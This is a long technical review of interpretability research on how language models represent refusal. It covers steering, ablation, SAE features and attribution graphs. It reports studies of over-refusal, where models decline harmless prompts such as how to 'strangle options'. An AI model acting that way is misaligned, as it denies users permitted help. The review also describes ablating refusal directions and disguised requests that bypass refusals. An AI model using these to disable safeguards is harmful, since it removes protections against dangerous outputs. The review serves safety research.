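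The paper gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions in Gemma, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, with 26 above it and 11 below. The directions for help with crimes and hate speech are nearly parallel, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal are almost at right angles, at −0.06. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero. Most of these directions therefore overlap considerably but are not the same.

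Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between the directions. When the researchers recomputed a direction from new prompts of the same kind, its cosine similarity with the original was typically above 0.95. Subject matter doesn't explain the differences well either, since politics and law came up in all eleven groups of prompts, and technology and health in ten. But the similarities between the directions may be a little inflated. The researchers computed ten of the eleven by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts, so anything peculiar to that pool appears in all ten.

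The researchers then steered each model along each direction on 100 prompts it should refuse and 100 it should answer. Steering made the models refuse more prompts of both kinds, except that refusals hardly changed when Qwen was steered along the direction for incomplete requests. The researchers describe the directions as a shared one-dimensional control knob for refusal.

The main results are weak evidence that refusal runs through one dimension, because of a ceiling effect. At the steering strengths used, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. Most of the results for Llama and Qwen were similar. If two interventions both make a model refuse nearly everything, their refusal rates have to be similar, whether they work through one mechanism or several.

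The paper's results at lower strengths are more useful. At one moderate strength, the advice direction made Gemma refuse 82% of the harmless prompts, while the directions for incomplete and unsupported requests made it refuse 38%. The refusal rate on the other prompts was above 90% in all three cases. The advice direction might simply have the same effect at a lower strength. To test that, we would compare over-refusal between directions at matched rates of proper refusal, but in Gemma those rates were already too close to 100% for the comparison to mean much.

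Llama offers a fairer test because weak steering left its refusal rates far below the ceiling. At the strongest of these weak settings, it refused 46% to 60% of the prompts it should refuse, depending on which of the eleven directions was used, and 30% to 34% of harmless prompts. This looks like a trade-off shared by all the directions, but the changes are small and the starting point is uncertain. The researchers built the test set so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group, yet in the detailed results, Llama without steering refused 44% of the prompts it should refuse and 26% of the harmless ones.

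The directions differ more clearly in the kind of refusal they produce. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for unsupported requests refused, saying it was a text-based AI without a body. Another model sorted a larger sample of steered replies by their reason for refusing. In Gemma, all the replies steered along the unsupported-requests direction cited a limit on the model's abilities, and all those steered along the advice direction cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced a safety refusal.

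The researchers also rewrote the prompts used to compute a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the direction and steered Gemma with it. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing a limitation rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect, and rewriting other prompts as safety requests raised safety refusals only modestly. These results and the earlier comparison of refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety suggest that the stream carries information about why a model is refusing as well as whether it will.

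### Why adding works when removing fails

Ablation results were less uniform than steering results. Removing the direction for one kind of refusal usually had little effect on refusals across the mixed set. But in the main results, removing a direction drawn from all the kinds affected most refusals, which the researchers take as evidence of a large shared component.

The appendix complicates this because a direction built from a plain mixture of all eleven kinds stopped fewer than half of the refusals on average, and the higher figures in the main results match directions built from more selected prompts. Two directions built from the same safety dataset also had very different effects on Gemma. An ablation may therefore fail because of how the researchers estimated the direction, rather than because that kind of refusal has a separate mechanism. In a separate test that is easier to interpret,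 removing a safety direction stopped nearly all of Gemma's refusals in several safety categories, but 34% to 45% of its refusals of incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanising requests remained.

Adding almost any of the directions causes refusals, but removing most of them doesn't stop refusals. The toy model can reproduce this if its signals are stronger. Suppose a harmful request produces (9, 9) instead of (5, 5), and the model still refuses when the total is above 6. Removing either a or b alone leaves a total of 9, so the model still refuses. Removing the mixed direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves a total of about 0.4, so it answers. Adding a or b to a harmless request still causes a refusal. Separate inputs to one total can therefore explain why more directions work when added than when removed, and why mixed directions can work better when removed.

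### A shared core of features

To find out what the eleven directions have in common, the researchers ranked SAE features for each kind of refusal by how much more often each feature was active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. Steering with an average of the top ten features also raised both proper refusals and over-refusals. Random sets of features had much weaker effects.

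In Gemma, they then compared the top 1,000 features for each kind. At each of the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features were on all eleven lists, about 5% of the 16,384 available. The other features on the lists were specific to one or a few kinds, such as terse replies that the model doesn't understand, or legal disclaimers. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of largely the same features.

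I think a shared core probably exists, but 1,000 features is a generous cut-off. Lists that long may include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, which would inflate the overlap. It also isn't clear that a shared feature means the same thing each time. GPT-4 labelled the features by looking at the prompts that activated them most. It linked one feature to requests with missing input when the prompts came from all the datasets, but to malware and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) when they came from a set about crime.

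The researchers also read the features at the token just before the reply. If many different assessments end in the same act of refusing, we would expect them to look alike there. A shared core at that point fits the output-channel reading well, but it would also fit a reflex. Testing whether the assessments themselves have much in common would require repeating the comparison at earlier layers and at the words of the request, which the researchers leave to future work.

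### How many dimensions are needed

Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, distinguish the number of directions that can control a behaviour from the number needed to control it. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions a subspace needs to control the behaviour reliably. A subspace is the set of all mixtures of some directions, with negative amounts allowed. One dimension was enough for safety refusals, even though several distinct directions gave comparable control. For refusal in general contexts, even five-dimensional subspaces did not reliably capture everything that could be steered.

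This makes the cones and the single direction easier to reconcile. A model can have several directions that each trigger refusal and still need only one of them. The finding also agrees with the ablation results for the eleven kinds, where removing a safety direction left many other refusals in place. "Refusal has one dimension" may be a fair summary for the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues studied, but a poor one for refusals in general.

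Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, argues that refusal involves more than one dimension even for harmful requests. He used pairs of prompts with similar topics and wording, such as breaking into a database and securing one, so his comparison is tighter than in most studies of refusal. Removing one direction suppressed most refusals in smaller Qwen models but not in larger ones. In the larger models, removing more directions had a larger effect, while removing random directions had none.

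However, most of the extra directions did not cause refusals when Winninger added them. They pass only half of the usual test, so the model may depend on them for something other than the decision to refuse. The larger models also reason in writing before they answer, and that text can also lead them to refuse, although the smaller models from the same family reason in writing too. Winninger says it is unclear what his subspace represents, and he considers measurement the study's main problem. Changing the instructions to the model that grades the replies can change the result, and even a human grader may not know how to score a bomb recipe whose main ingredient is soap.

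Other evidence for extra dimensions comes from describing activations without changing them. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts principal components, the axes along which a set of activations varies most. It took substantially more of these axes to account for 80% of the variation in over-refusals than in refusals of harmful requests. This is a reason to doubt that adjusting one direction could fix over-refusal. But the variation includes everything that differs between the prompts, such as their subjects and phrasing, and the model may use very little of it in deciding whether to refuse.

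*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that refusal is nonlinear, so no set of straight directions would describe it properly. The researchers compressed the activations of six small models into a few dimensions and measured how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separated, on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. For Qwen2-1.5B, principal component analysis (PCA), which uses straight axes, gave a best score of −0.44. UMAP, which can bend the space to keep neighbouring points together, gave −0.89. The other five models showed the same pattern.

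I don't think these scores support the conclusion. PCA finds the axes with the most variation, which need not be the ones that separate harmful from harmless prompts, so a poor score doesn't rule out another axis that would separate them well. UMAP tends to pull neighbouring points into compact groups, which score well on this measure even if a flat boundary would have separated the original points. The researchers also labelled prompts by whether they were harmful, not by whether the model refused them. They computed difference-in-means directions but did not test whether changing the activations changed refusals. Their results concern the shape of the data on harmful and harmless prompts, and the mechanism of refusal could still be linear.

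### What the number of dimensions says about the decision

More dimensions would not make refusal a richer decision. Take System A, the imaginary word filter that refuses anything containing "kill". We could give it separate word lists for violence, drugs and fraud, each with its own direction at right angles to the others, and have it refuse whenever any signal is high. Removing one direction would leave the other two working, so switching refusal off would require removing all three. But the system would still only be matching words, and it would still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

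A single dimension also wouldn't make the decision a poor one. System B weighs severity, intent and benefit, then writes its conclusion as one number. Later layers can't recover the three estimates from that number, so any weighing has to happen before it is written or use information elsewhere in the stream.

The different kinds of refusal are slightly better evidence that refusal is a complex decision, because a model that cites its lack of a body for one request and the law for another has at least distinguished the two. But it might distinguish them by cue words too, such as "draw" or "transcribe" for requests beyond its abilities and "steal" for crimes.

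Representational independence keeps only directions that don't affect each other's signals, which is close to the opposite of interaction. Finding many such directions is therefore not a sign that considerations interact, as they do in System B. A model with many of them would look more like System A with extra word lists, unless later layers do something more complicated than add the signals.

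## How models represent harm separately from refusal

Most of the experiments so far could not separate a signal for harm from a signal for refusal, because the models refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. Researchers can separate the two signals by studying cases where a model mistakenly refuses a harmless question or answers a harmful request.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark in which innocent questions contain words such as "kill" or "strangle". Llama 3, for example, would not explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, or how to "sever my employment with a company".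 The harmful requests that the models answered came from SORRY-Bench, which has 44 categories of unsafe request, including some that models often accept.

### Two positions, two groupings

The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last template token, just before the reply. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request.

They chose these positions because the template tokens affect refusal. Without those tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' rates fell by about 15 percentage points. Because the requests themselves had not changed, Zhao and colleagues hypothesised that the models represent harm at the end of the instruction and form the refusal signal mainly over the template tokens.

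To test this, they calculated two averages at each position and layer, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other activations by which average they were closer to:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

Here h is the activation. A positive score groups a request with the refused harmful ones, and a negative score with the answered harmless ones. The averages exclude requests the model handled wrongly, so the scores of those requests show whether an activation depends more on harm or on refusal.

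As an example with invented numbers, the question about strangling options might have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the harmful average and 0.7 with the harmless one at the end of the instruction, for a score of −0.2. Just before the reply, the similarities might be 0.8 and 0.5, for a score of 0.3. The model would have represented the question as harmless but still refused it.

On average, the mistakes in all three models followed this pattern:

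| Request | Closer average at the end of the instruction | Closer average just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the grouping by refusal appeared in early layers, while in Llama 2 it appeared only in later layers. The researchers also tested the neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the instruction was the only one where wrongly refused and wrongly accepted instructions both fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model.

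The comparison was less clean than it looks in the table. The researchers sorted requests into refused and answered ones separately for each position, and for the earlier position they used the model's replies to prompts without the template tokens. Some of the harmful requests counted as answered there may therefore be ordinary ones that the model would normally refuse, and these would resemble the average of the refused harmful requests. A second analysis of Llama 2 avoids this problem by giving each request a score at both positions. The harmless requests that Llama 2 refused still had low harm scores, and many of the harmful ones it answered had positive scores.

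### How often the signals disagree

Zhao and colleagues also used the harm score as a classifier, calling a request harmful if its score at the end of the instruction, averaged over all layers, was above zero. The results show how often individual mistakes fit the pattern:

| Model | Refused harmless requests that scored as harmless | Answered harmful requests that scored as harmful |
|---|---|---|
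| Llama 2 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

In the first column, the harm score usually classifies the request correctly even when the model responds wrongly. So when these models refuse a safe request, the harm signal has seldom marked it as dangerous. Refusal must also depend on something else, which matters for the view that refusal is a reflex.

The second column is weaker evidence of a mismatch. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the harm score missed more than 40% of the harmful requests that the models answered. The models may have answered those requests because they did not represent them as harmful, in which case the two signals agreed.

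### What steering towards harm does

The results so far are correlations. To see whether the harm signal affects behaviour, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by difference-in-means at the last token of the instruction and added it to the activations of harmless requests. For comparison, they did the same with a refusal direction from the last template token.

The harmfulness direction caused Llama 3 to refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction caused it to refuse up to 100%. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that models use the harm signal in deciding whether to refuse, but that it is not always enough to cause a refusal.

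The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. By comparison, the activations of new requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction if the model refused them and −0.14 if it answered them.

However, refusal rates can't show whether a direction makes a request seem harmful or triggers a refusal directly. The yoga example has the same ambiguity.

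### The reply inversion task

To separate these possibilities, Zhao and colleagues followed requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room" with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

In ordinary conversation, a harmful request leads to a refusal and a harmless one to an agreeable reply. Here the link is reversed, since "No", the refusal-like word, means that the request is harmless. Without steering, the model should say "No" about the lights. The two possible effects of an added direction now lead to different answers:

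| Effect of the added direction | Reply to an ordinary harmless request | Answer in the inversion task |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the request seem harmful | Refusal | Changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Pushes the model towards refusing | Refusal | Stays at "No" |

In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" unchanged. For harmful requests, where the correct answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The researchers found similar patterns with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3.

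This separates the directions causally because only the activations change, not the request or the question. If both directions carried the same signal, adding either should move the answer the same way. A general push towards refusal would have kept the answer at "No", so the harmfulness direction, which flips it to "Certainly", must do something other than make the model refuse.

The test is weaker evidence about the refusal direction. If adding this direction made the request seem more harmful but pushed the model even harder towards words like "No", the answer would still be "No" and we would miss the change in judgement. The reverse test has the same problem, because subtracting the direction pushes the model towards agreeable words, and the answer was already "Certainly". When the researchers subtracted it on harmless requests, the models tended to answer "Certainly", which is agreeable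 but wrong. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would show whether the refusal direction also changes the judgement, but every version of the task in the paper uses "Certainly" and "No".

The researchers also added the directions at different tokens, with the harmfulness direction only at those before the inversion question and the refusal direction at every input token, including the template. They added the refusal direction everywhere because, in Qwen2, it had almost no effect when they added it only to the instruction. That result suggests that the refusal direction does not change how the model assesses a request at the instruction tokens. But it could also mean that a direction taken from the template tokens has no effect at other positions, whatever it represents.

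When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the task in 2026, steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and initially 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result did not hold up in a comparison with random directions of the same strength, where the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed answers towards "safe". He therefore makes his causal claim only for the Qwen model. The original study has a partial control, because directions taken from other tokens near the end of the instruction flipped fewer answers than the one from its last token in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

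### Different harms, similar refusals

If the harm signal comes from an assessment of the request, it might differ between a request for hate speech and one for political propaganda. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for several risk categories. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 with the other refusal directions, which is consistent with the near-parallel refusal directions for hate speech and help with crimes in Gemma.

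The differences between the harmfulness directions also affected the model's answers. The researchers gave Qwen2 the inversion task with requests involving hate, harassment or violence, and subtracted a harmfulness direction to turn "Certainly" into "No". The results depended on which category the direction came from:

| Source of the harmfulness direction | Share of answers that were "No" |
|---|---|
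| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |

This is what we would expect on the output-channel reading, in which varied assessments lead to much the same refusal signal. The harmfulness directions were also more distinct in Llama 3 and Qwen2 than in the older Llama 2.

But the categories differ in subject as well as in the kind of harm. Subtracting the average for general harmless requests from the average for harmful requests about elections leaves information about elections in the direction, which alone would make it differ from a direction for violence. Subject matter can't easily explain why the direction for adult content worked so well on hate and violence. It might help explain why the one for political campaigning worked badly, although requests for campaign material may also be milder. To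 separate harm from subject, the researchers would need to compare the harmful requests in each category with harmless requests about the same subject.

### Whether the directions are really separate

A low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that a model represents harm and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues calculated the harmful side of both directions mainly from harmful requests that the model refused, and the main difference was the token position. A model could store the same information along different directions at different positions.

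Reblitz-Richardson's measurements on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, show that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions can depend heavily on where in the text each is taken. The harm direction from the instruction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction from later in the text, but 0.977 with one from the same token. He attributes the high similarity to overlap between the sets of requests used to find the two directions. Within the model's written reasoning, the similarity was 0.49.

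Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, offer a better answer to the objection about position. They first repeated the comparison of prompt positions in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the two directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and moved apart in the late ones. They then computed both directions again from the opening tokens of the replies:

harm in replies = (average over harmful replies) − (average over harmless replies)

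refusal in replies = (average over refusals) − (average over harmful replies)

For the second direction, the researchers used refusals and harmful replies to the same requests, obtaining the harmful replies by ablating the refusal direction. The request's subject and harmfulness therefore stay constant while the model's behaviour changes, which was not true of most earlier refusal directions.

In the late layers, the harm directions from the prompts and the replies lined up with each other, as did the two refusal directions. Harm and refusal were nearly at right angles at both positions. This pattern suggests that position alone does not explain the low similarity between harm and refusal. Chua and colleagues report the same structure in five model families. In the middle layers, though, all four directions lay close to a single axis, so a claim that models represent harm and refusal separately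 has to specify which layers it covers.

Like Zhao and colleagues, they also found that harm signals can persist when an attack makes refusal fail.

Refusals unrelated to harm give another reason to distinguish harm from refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals for safety reasons share a dominant direction. A question that nobody can answer need not be dangerous, so the shared direction can't simply represent harm. However, representations from safety refusals transferred to knowledge refusals more readily than the reverse, so safety refusals may also have a component of their own. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* likewise found that the harm direction in a multilingual model was nearly at right angles to the change that accompanies refusal.

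Zhao and colleagues found that, just before the reply, harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the refused harmful ones. This fits less well with *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, which found that such requests overlapped with the ones the model answered when projected onto the main refusal direction. If a model can refuse a harmless request with so little signal along that direction, some over-refusals may depend on other directions. That would agree with the same study's finding that over-refusals vary along more axes than refusals of harmful requests.

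### How much assessment lies behind the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues call the harm score the model's "belief" about whether a request is harmful. This term is stronger than the measurement supports, because a positive score means only that an activation is closer to one average than to another.

Two crude rules could produce the same mismatch. Suppose System A, the word filter from earlier, also had a score for harm. Its refusal score would still rise whenever "kill" appeared, but its harm score would not rise if the next few words included "lights" or "process". System A would then refuse the question about killing the lights while its harm score stayed at zero. The harm score would be more accurate than the refusal score, but it would still come from a list of words and exceptions. Separate signals are therefore evidence of an additional step before refusal, but that step might be quite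 simple.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to suspect that some harm signals are simple. The researchers examined probes that detect malicious requests from a model's activations. These probes tended to do poorly on new kinds of data. Methods that use only short sequences of words did about as well as the probes. In controlled experiments, including some on datasets cleaned of harmful meaning, the researchers found that the probes had learned trigger words and patterns in how people phrase instructions.

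Trigger words can't fully explain the results of Zhao and colleagues, because the XSTest questions are full of them and still mostly scored as harmless. But a refused XSTest question could be close to the harmless average partly because of its phrasing. That average included XSTest questions that the models had answered, which are similar in style to the refused ones, while many of the harmful examples in the paper are commands to create or develop something.

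The harm score also did badly on text unlike the requests that defined it. In ToxicChat, a set of conversations between users and chatbots, the Llama 3 version flagged only 32% of the unsafe examples. The Llama 2 version flagged 73% of the unsafe examples but also 65% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. On passages that OpenAI uses to evaluate content moderation, the Qwen2 version flagged 40% of the hateful ones.

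Adding a few similar examples to the harmful average raised that last figure to 92%. The activations may therefore contain information about hate that the original average missed, which would fit the differences between risk categories. But the reported scores for this dataset cover only harmful passages, so they don't show whether moving the harmful average closer to such passages also makes the classifier flag more harmless ones.

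The steering results suggest that the refusal mechanism uses the harm signal, though to different degrees in different models. Reblitz-Richardson measured this more directly with pairs of matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help handling them honestly. He copied activations from the model's run on one request into its run on the other and recorded the change in the refusal signal. He then repeated the test, copying only the part of the activations along the harm direction.

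The harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the full change in OLMo-3, 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. The samples were small, with 42 pairs for OLMo-3 and 19 for Qwen, and the experiment measured the refusal signal rather than actual refusals. The harm signal seems to contribute in all three models, but in OLMo-3 about two-thirds of the change came from other differences between the requests, which the harm direction does not capture.

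## Which features push the refusal direction up or down

The harm direction explains only part of what moves the refusal signal. To find the rest, researchers split activations into SAE features and measure how each one affects refusal downstream.

### The refusal gradient

Lee, Breck and Arditi, who set out the three-stage account of refusal in a short 2025 research post, used calculus to do this in Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model. They started with R, the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15, measured at the last template token. They then calculated how a small change to an activation x at layer 5 would affect R. The result is a vector, ∇ₓR, which they call the refusal gradient. It points in the direction in which moving x slightly would raise R fastest.

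An SAE feature has a direction too, dᵢ, which is the vector it adds to the activation for each unit of its activity. The dot product

scoreᵢ = dᵢ · ∇ₓR

estimates how much R would rise if feature i became one unit more active. Every token in the prompt has its own activation, so the researchers added up each feature's scores across the tokens.

For a small example, suppose that a toy model's early activation holds three numbers, and that the layers in between turn them into a refusal signal like this:

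R = x₁(4 + x₂) − 2x₃

The gradient is then (4 + x₂, x₁, −2). A request with the activation (3, 0, 1) has a signal of 10 and a gradient of (4, 3, −2). If the model refuses whenever R is above 12, it will answer this request, which is just below the threshold.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Actual change in R from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.8 | 5.28 |
| Greetings | (0, 0, 1) | −2 | −2 |
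| Gardening | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0 | −0.48 |

Adding one unit of the threat feature raises R to 15.28, so the model refuses. The scores for threats and gardening are slightly inaccurate because x₁ and x₂ multiply each other, which makes the gradient change as the activation changes. For the same reason, each score applies to only one prompt. At the activation (0, 0, 1), the gradient is (4, 0, −2) and the threat feature scores 2.4, half its previous score.

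A feature can score highly on a prompt where it is inactive, because the score estimates what would happen if the feature became stronger. Some related methods multiply the score by the feature's current activity to estimate what it actually contributes. Lee, Breck and Arditi did not, so their rankings show which concerns would make Gemma refuse a request, whether or not the request raised them.

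### A request about hugging

The researchers wrote three requests that Gemma answered but came close to refusing. One asked it to develop a strategy for hugging a person. A few features had a much stronger effect than the rest. Features for sexual content, sexual violence and domination were among those that pushed hardest towards refusal, while features for greetings in various languages, farewells and social gestures were among those that pushed hardest against it.

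To test the top features, the researchers added them one at a time to the prompt tokens, but not to the tokens of Gemma's reply. Gemma then refused, and its refusals reflected the added feature. On a request about testing the effects of a new bacterium in a laboratory, an "infectious disease" feature produced a refusal that mentioned a "potentially dangerous pathogen". On a request about getting a client to pay for a service, the top features concerned scams, fakes and hiding things.

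In the yoga example, by contrast, the model made up a danger. Arditi pointed out that in these cases the stated reason matched the feature that caused the refusal.

The results fit the output-channel reading, since several different concerns raise the same signal and also affect what the refusal is about. But a reflex could respond the same way. System A, the word filter, would also refuse a request if we inserted the word "scam". The greeting features distinguish the two readings slightly better because they suggest that friendly meanings can offset alarming ones. However, the evidence for that comes from the gradient, and a simple points system can also subtract points.

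The authors describe the work as preliminary, and told a reader that the three prompts were "very cherry-picked". The method is sensitive to phrasing, and it did not find very interpretable features for prompts that were not borderline. They tested one model with about two billion parameters and calculated gradients at one early layer. Their findings therefore cover borderline requests, where a small change can alter the outcome, and we can infer little from them about how Gemma handles openly dangerous requests.

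### Harm features and refusal features

An "infectious disease" feature could affect the reply directly or by first activating refusal features. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They took harmful requests from seven categories and listed the features that most influenced refusal in each category. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all the lists, and the researchers called these refusal features. They called the others harm features. They then suppressed the harm features and measured how much the activity of the refusal features fell at the template tokens:

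suppression = (activity before − activity after) / activity before

They also measured the drop in the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot". For comparison, they repeated the test on random sets with 100 times as many features.

| Model | Features suppressed | Fall in refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
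| Llama | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues suppressed Llama's harm features while holding its refusal features at their original values. Llama rarely stopped refusing, so its harm features seem to work mostly through the refusal features. The harm features had more effect on their own in Gemma, where the researchers think they may also influence refusal directly.

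The activity of the two groups of features can also change by different amounts. The researchers compared harmful requests reworded to look innocent with openly harmful versions. When the disguise worked on Llama, its refusal features were 40% less active than for the open version, but its harm features were only 10% less active. Something besides these harm features must therefore affect the refusal features. In Gemma, the activity of both groups fell substantially, by 73% and 49% respectively.

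The labels "harm" and "refusal" are less precise than they sound. A feature that appeared on six of the seven lists would count as a harm feature even if it responded to apologies. The researchers also considered only features whose directions were similar to the refusal direction, so a feature for chemistry, for example, would probably have been left out. They acknowledge that this may have excluded relevant features.

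### Tracing a refusal in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to trace refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The work did not start from a refusal direction. An attribution graph starts from one output token and works back through the features that contributed to it, directly or through other features. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so the researchers traced back from "I".

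In the main example, the user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Mixing the two releases a toxic gas, and Haiku refuses, although it will write an advertisement for either product alone. In the graph, features for the individual words activate a group of features about the dangers of mixing cleaning products. That group activates features for a harmful request from a human, which activate features for refusing and finally for saying "I".

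The researchers checked the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time:

| Features suppressed | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Writes something like a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between a human and an assistant | Gives a warning straight away instead of refusing |

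The second row is the most useful here. Suppressing the harmful-request features stopped Haiku from refusing, but it still represented the danger and focused its reply on it. Its assessment of the request therefore contained more than a signal to refuse, and that extra information could affect the output by another route. This is hard to reconcile with refusal being a pure reflex, because little assessment would then remain once the refusal was gone.

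The third row shows that refusal also depends on the setting. Features for warning the user would have activated, but the features for the assistant role and for refusal normally suppressed them. The researchers suspect that post-training pushed Haiku towards a standard refusal even where a warning would have been suitable.

Lindsey and colleagues then estimated how features connect across many prompts. They found that features for particular subjects, such as assassination, blackmail and criminals, feed into a general harmful-request feature. The subject features were active in ordinary text as well as in conversations, while the general feature was mostly active when a human asked an assistant for something harmful. They also found very few refusal features when they trained their feature dictionaries only on pretraining data. They suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of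 harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combines these into a general category that triggers refusal. Arditi and colleagues' results on base models are consistent with this.

The researchers compare this structure to a funnel and leave open how narrow it gets. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, they found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals, which fits the shared core found in Gemma. But these features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggested something more complicated than one linear classifier.

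Attribution graphs do not explain why a model attends to one word rather than another. They also include only active features, so they cannot show why a model did not refuse.

### A small circuit for the refusal signal

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, asked how many of a model's internal connections are needed to produce the refusal signal. They treated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a network of connected attention and MLP outputs. They erased the refusal direction throughout the model, then restored the normal values of a few connections and checked whether the signal came back. Restoring 699 of the 260,956 connections, about 0.3%, recovered 98.8% of the signal on new prompts.

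In a second test, they disrupted a larger set of 3,000 connections, which cut the refusal rate from 93.8% to 20.3%. They then restored only the original projection onto the refusal direction, a single number at each token of the prompt. This recovered 94.2% of the loss in the model's tendency to begin a refusal. This is stronger evidence for a bottleneck than ablating the direction alone, because the researchers damaged the upstream computation and then restored most of its effect through the direction. They add that the result doesn't show that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

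The same method needed over 16,000 connections to rebuild a comparable signal for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. So refusal looks compact compared with sycophancy in the same model.

But a small circuit can compute a complicated rule. Each connection joins whole components, and one MLP block contains thousands of neurons that can combine their inputs in many ways. The experiment also erased only the refusal direction, so most of what the model had computed about the request was still in the stream, and the 699 connections did not have to recompute it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore describe the circuit as rebuilding the signal after this particular damage, not as the full process that forms it from the text.

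### Adding up cues or weighing them in context

The features that feed the refusal signal could combine in two ways. A model that adds up cues gives every feature a fixed weight:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where a₁ and a₂ are the activities of two features and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. A model that weighs cues in context also has terms such as w₁₂a₁a₂, so the effect of one feature depends on another.

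Haiku refuses when bleach and ammonia appear together, but not when either appears alone. A points system with a cut-off can behave the same way, so this isn't clear evidence that Haiku weighs cues in context. For example, one model might give each alarming product 4 points, while another gives each 1 point and adds 6 if bleach and ammonia appear together. If both models refuse above 6 points, both will refuse the pair but neither product alone.

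| Products in the advertisement | Fixed points | Points with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 4, writes it | 1, writes it |
| Ammonia | 4, writes it | 1, writes it |
| Bleach and ammonia | 8, refuses | 8, refuses |
| Bleach and razor blades | 8, refuses | 2, writes it |

The two models differ only in the last row. The first would refuse any advertisement with two slightly alarming products, including an ordinary supermarket ad, while the second responds to a particular combination.

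Haiku's features suggest that it is closer to the second model. It has a group of features for the dangers of this mixture, and suppressing them was enough to stop the refusal. A fixed-points model would not require them. Haiku may have memorised a common household warning rather than worked out any chemistry, but that would still be an interaction between the two ingredients.

Haiku's handling of requests about bombs provides a more direct test. When a user openly asks how to make one, features for "bomb" and "make" combine to activate features for making a bomb, which then activate the harmful-request features. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a disguised request that Haiku began to answer even after writing the word "bomb" itself. They hypothesized that it had not yet connected the word with the request to make one. Haiku could refuse at once when they strengthened a feature for making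 a bomb at that word. But strengthening features that respond to "bomb" more generally raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, and refusal never became the most likely outcome.

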